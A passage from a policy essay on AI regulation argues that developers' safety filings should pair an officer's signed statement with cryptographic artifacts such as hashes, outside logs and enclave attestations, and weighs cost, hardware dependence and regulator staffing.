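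Defenders of cryptographic proof can fairly reply that a glossy 200-page system card also inspires more confidence than it deserves. A filing could reduce the risk of misplaced confidence by marking unproven claims as clearly as proven ones, though some readers would still look only at the proven ones.

Cost is a weaker objection than it seems. The computing for a short test costs little, even in an enclave, though the engineers and lawyers are expensive. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California does from its heavier duties. ARI's blueprint would cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that one set of verification tools could demonstrate compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements,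 which would save money. That would require regulators to accept the same evidence, which they haven't yet agreed to do. Even if the law exempts small companies, large customers might demand artifacts from them.

Artifacts could also make regulators dependent on a few chip makers and cloud firms. Harack thinks that current secure hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. A domestic regulator faces less capable opponents, but it still needs an alternative if someone breaks a popular chip or its maker refuses to cooperate. The law should therefore state what the evidence must establish and let developers choose between enclaves, mathematical proofs and re-runs. It could also require supervision of issuers. Under eIDAS, qualified providers undergo an audit at least every two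 years, and courts presume that a provider was at fault if its breach of duty causes damage, unless the provider proves otherwise. A chip maker doesn't take on those duties just because its chips sign reports.

Finally, regulators may lack the staff to use the evidence. Software can check thousands of signatures and hashes, but someone has to read the transcripts and judge the tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three later wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident.

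ARI expects that government could maintain the expertise but probably couldn't handle the volume of work, so it leaves room for private verifiers. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Artifacts would relieve officials of the routine checks but could also add to their workload, because a developer that can easily prove thousands of results may well submit them all.

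### A combined filing

A better arrangement would keep the statement and require a named officer to cite an artifact for each claim that one can support. She would mark the claims that rest on staff records, on her own knowledge or on judgement. For the model with the pathogen test, part of the filing might look like this:

| Claim | Basis | What the officer cites |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave no dangerous answers to 160 questions about pathogens | Artifact | Hash of the outside server's receipt |
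| The test ended before release | Artifact | The entry in an outside log, dated 10 March |
| The released weights are the ones tested | Artifact | Hash of the weights, and attestations from the public service |
| Engineers changed the system prompt on 11 March | Staff record | Hash of the change log, with the reason for the edit |
| The volunteers in the laboratory trial were novices | Staff record | Hash of the recruiters' notes |
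| Nobody ran this test on the model or its variants at any other time | Officer's knowledge | The names of the people she asked |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement | Her reasons, and any written dissent |

The outside server signs its receipt first, and the officer then copies the receipt's hash into her statement, so she can't later claim that she meant a different test. She signs the complete statement with her own key because the company's seal alone would show where the filing came from but not who had taken responsibility for it. In the EU she could use a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. An outside log records the signed statement before the release.

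The regulator's software could check the artifacts within minutes. If a hash didn't match, the officer would have to explain why, but the mismatch alone wouldn't count as a violation. The engineers may only have quantized the weights, in which case the officer could add evidence that the smaller model behaves like the tested one. Officials could spend most of their time on the last four rows.

Those rows would also be easier to enforce than a general assurance that the company tests its models. If an employee revealed nine earlier runs, the regulator would know which sentence was false and who had signed it. California's law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith, and the list of people the officer asked would help a court decide whether hers was reasonable. The last row is harder to prove false, because a careful judgement can turn out badly. But if the officer had written to a colleague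 that she considered the risk unacceptable, that message would be evidence that she lied when she signed.

The public version could leave out dangerous details but keep the hashes, so that a court could later check the full records against them. A developer could already file this way in California, but it would need an officer willing to sign the row about other runs. If nobody at the company would sign it, the regulator would have good reason to ask about those runs.
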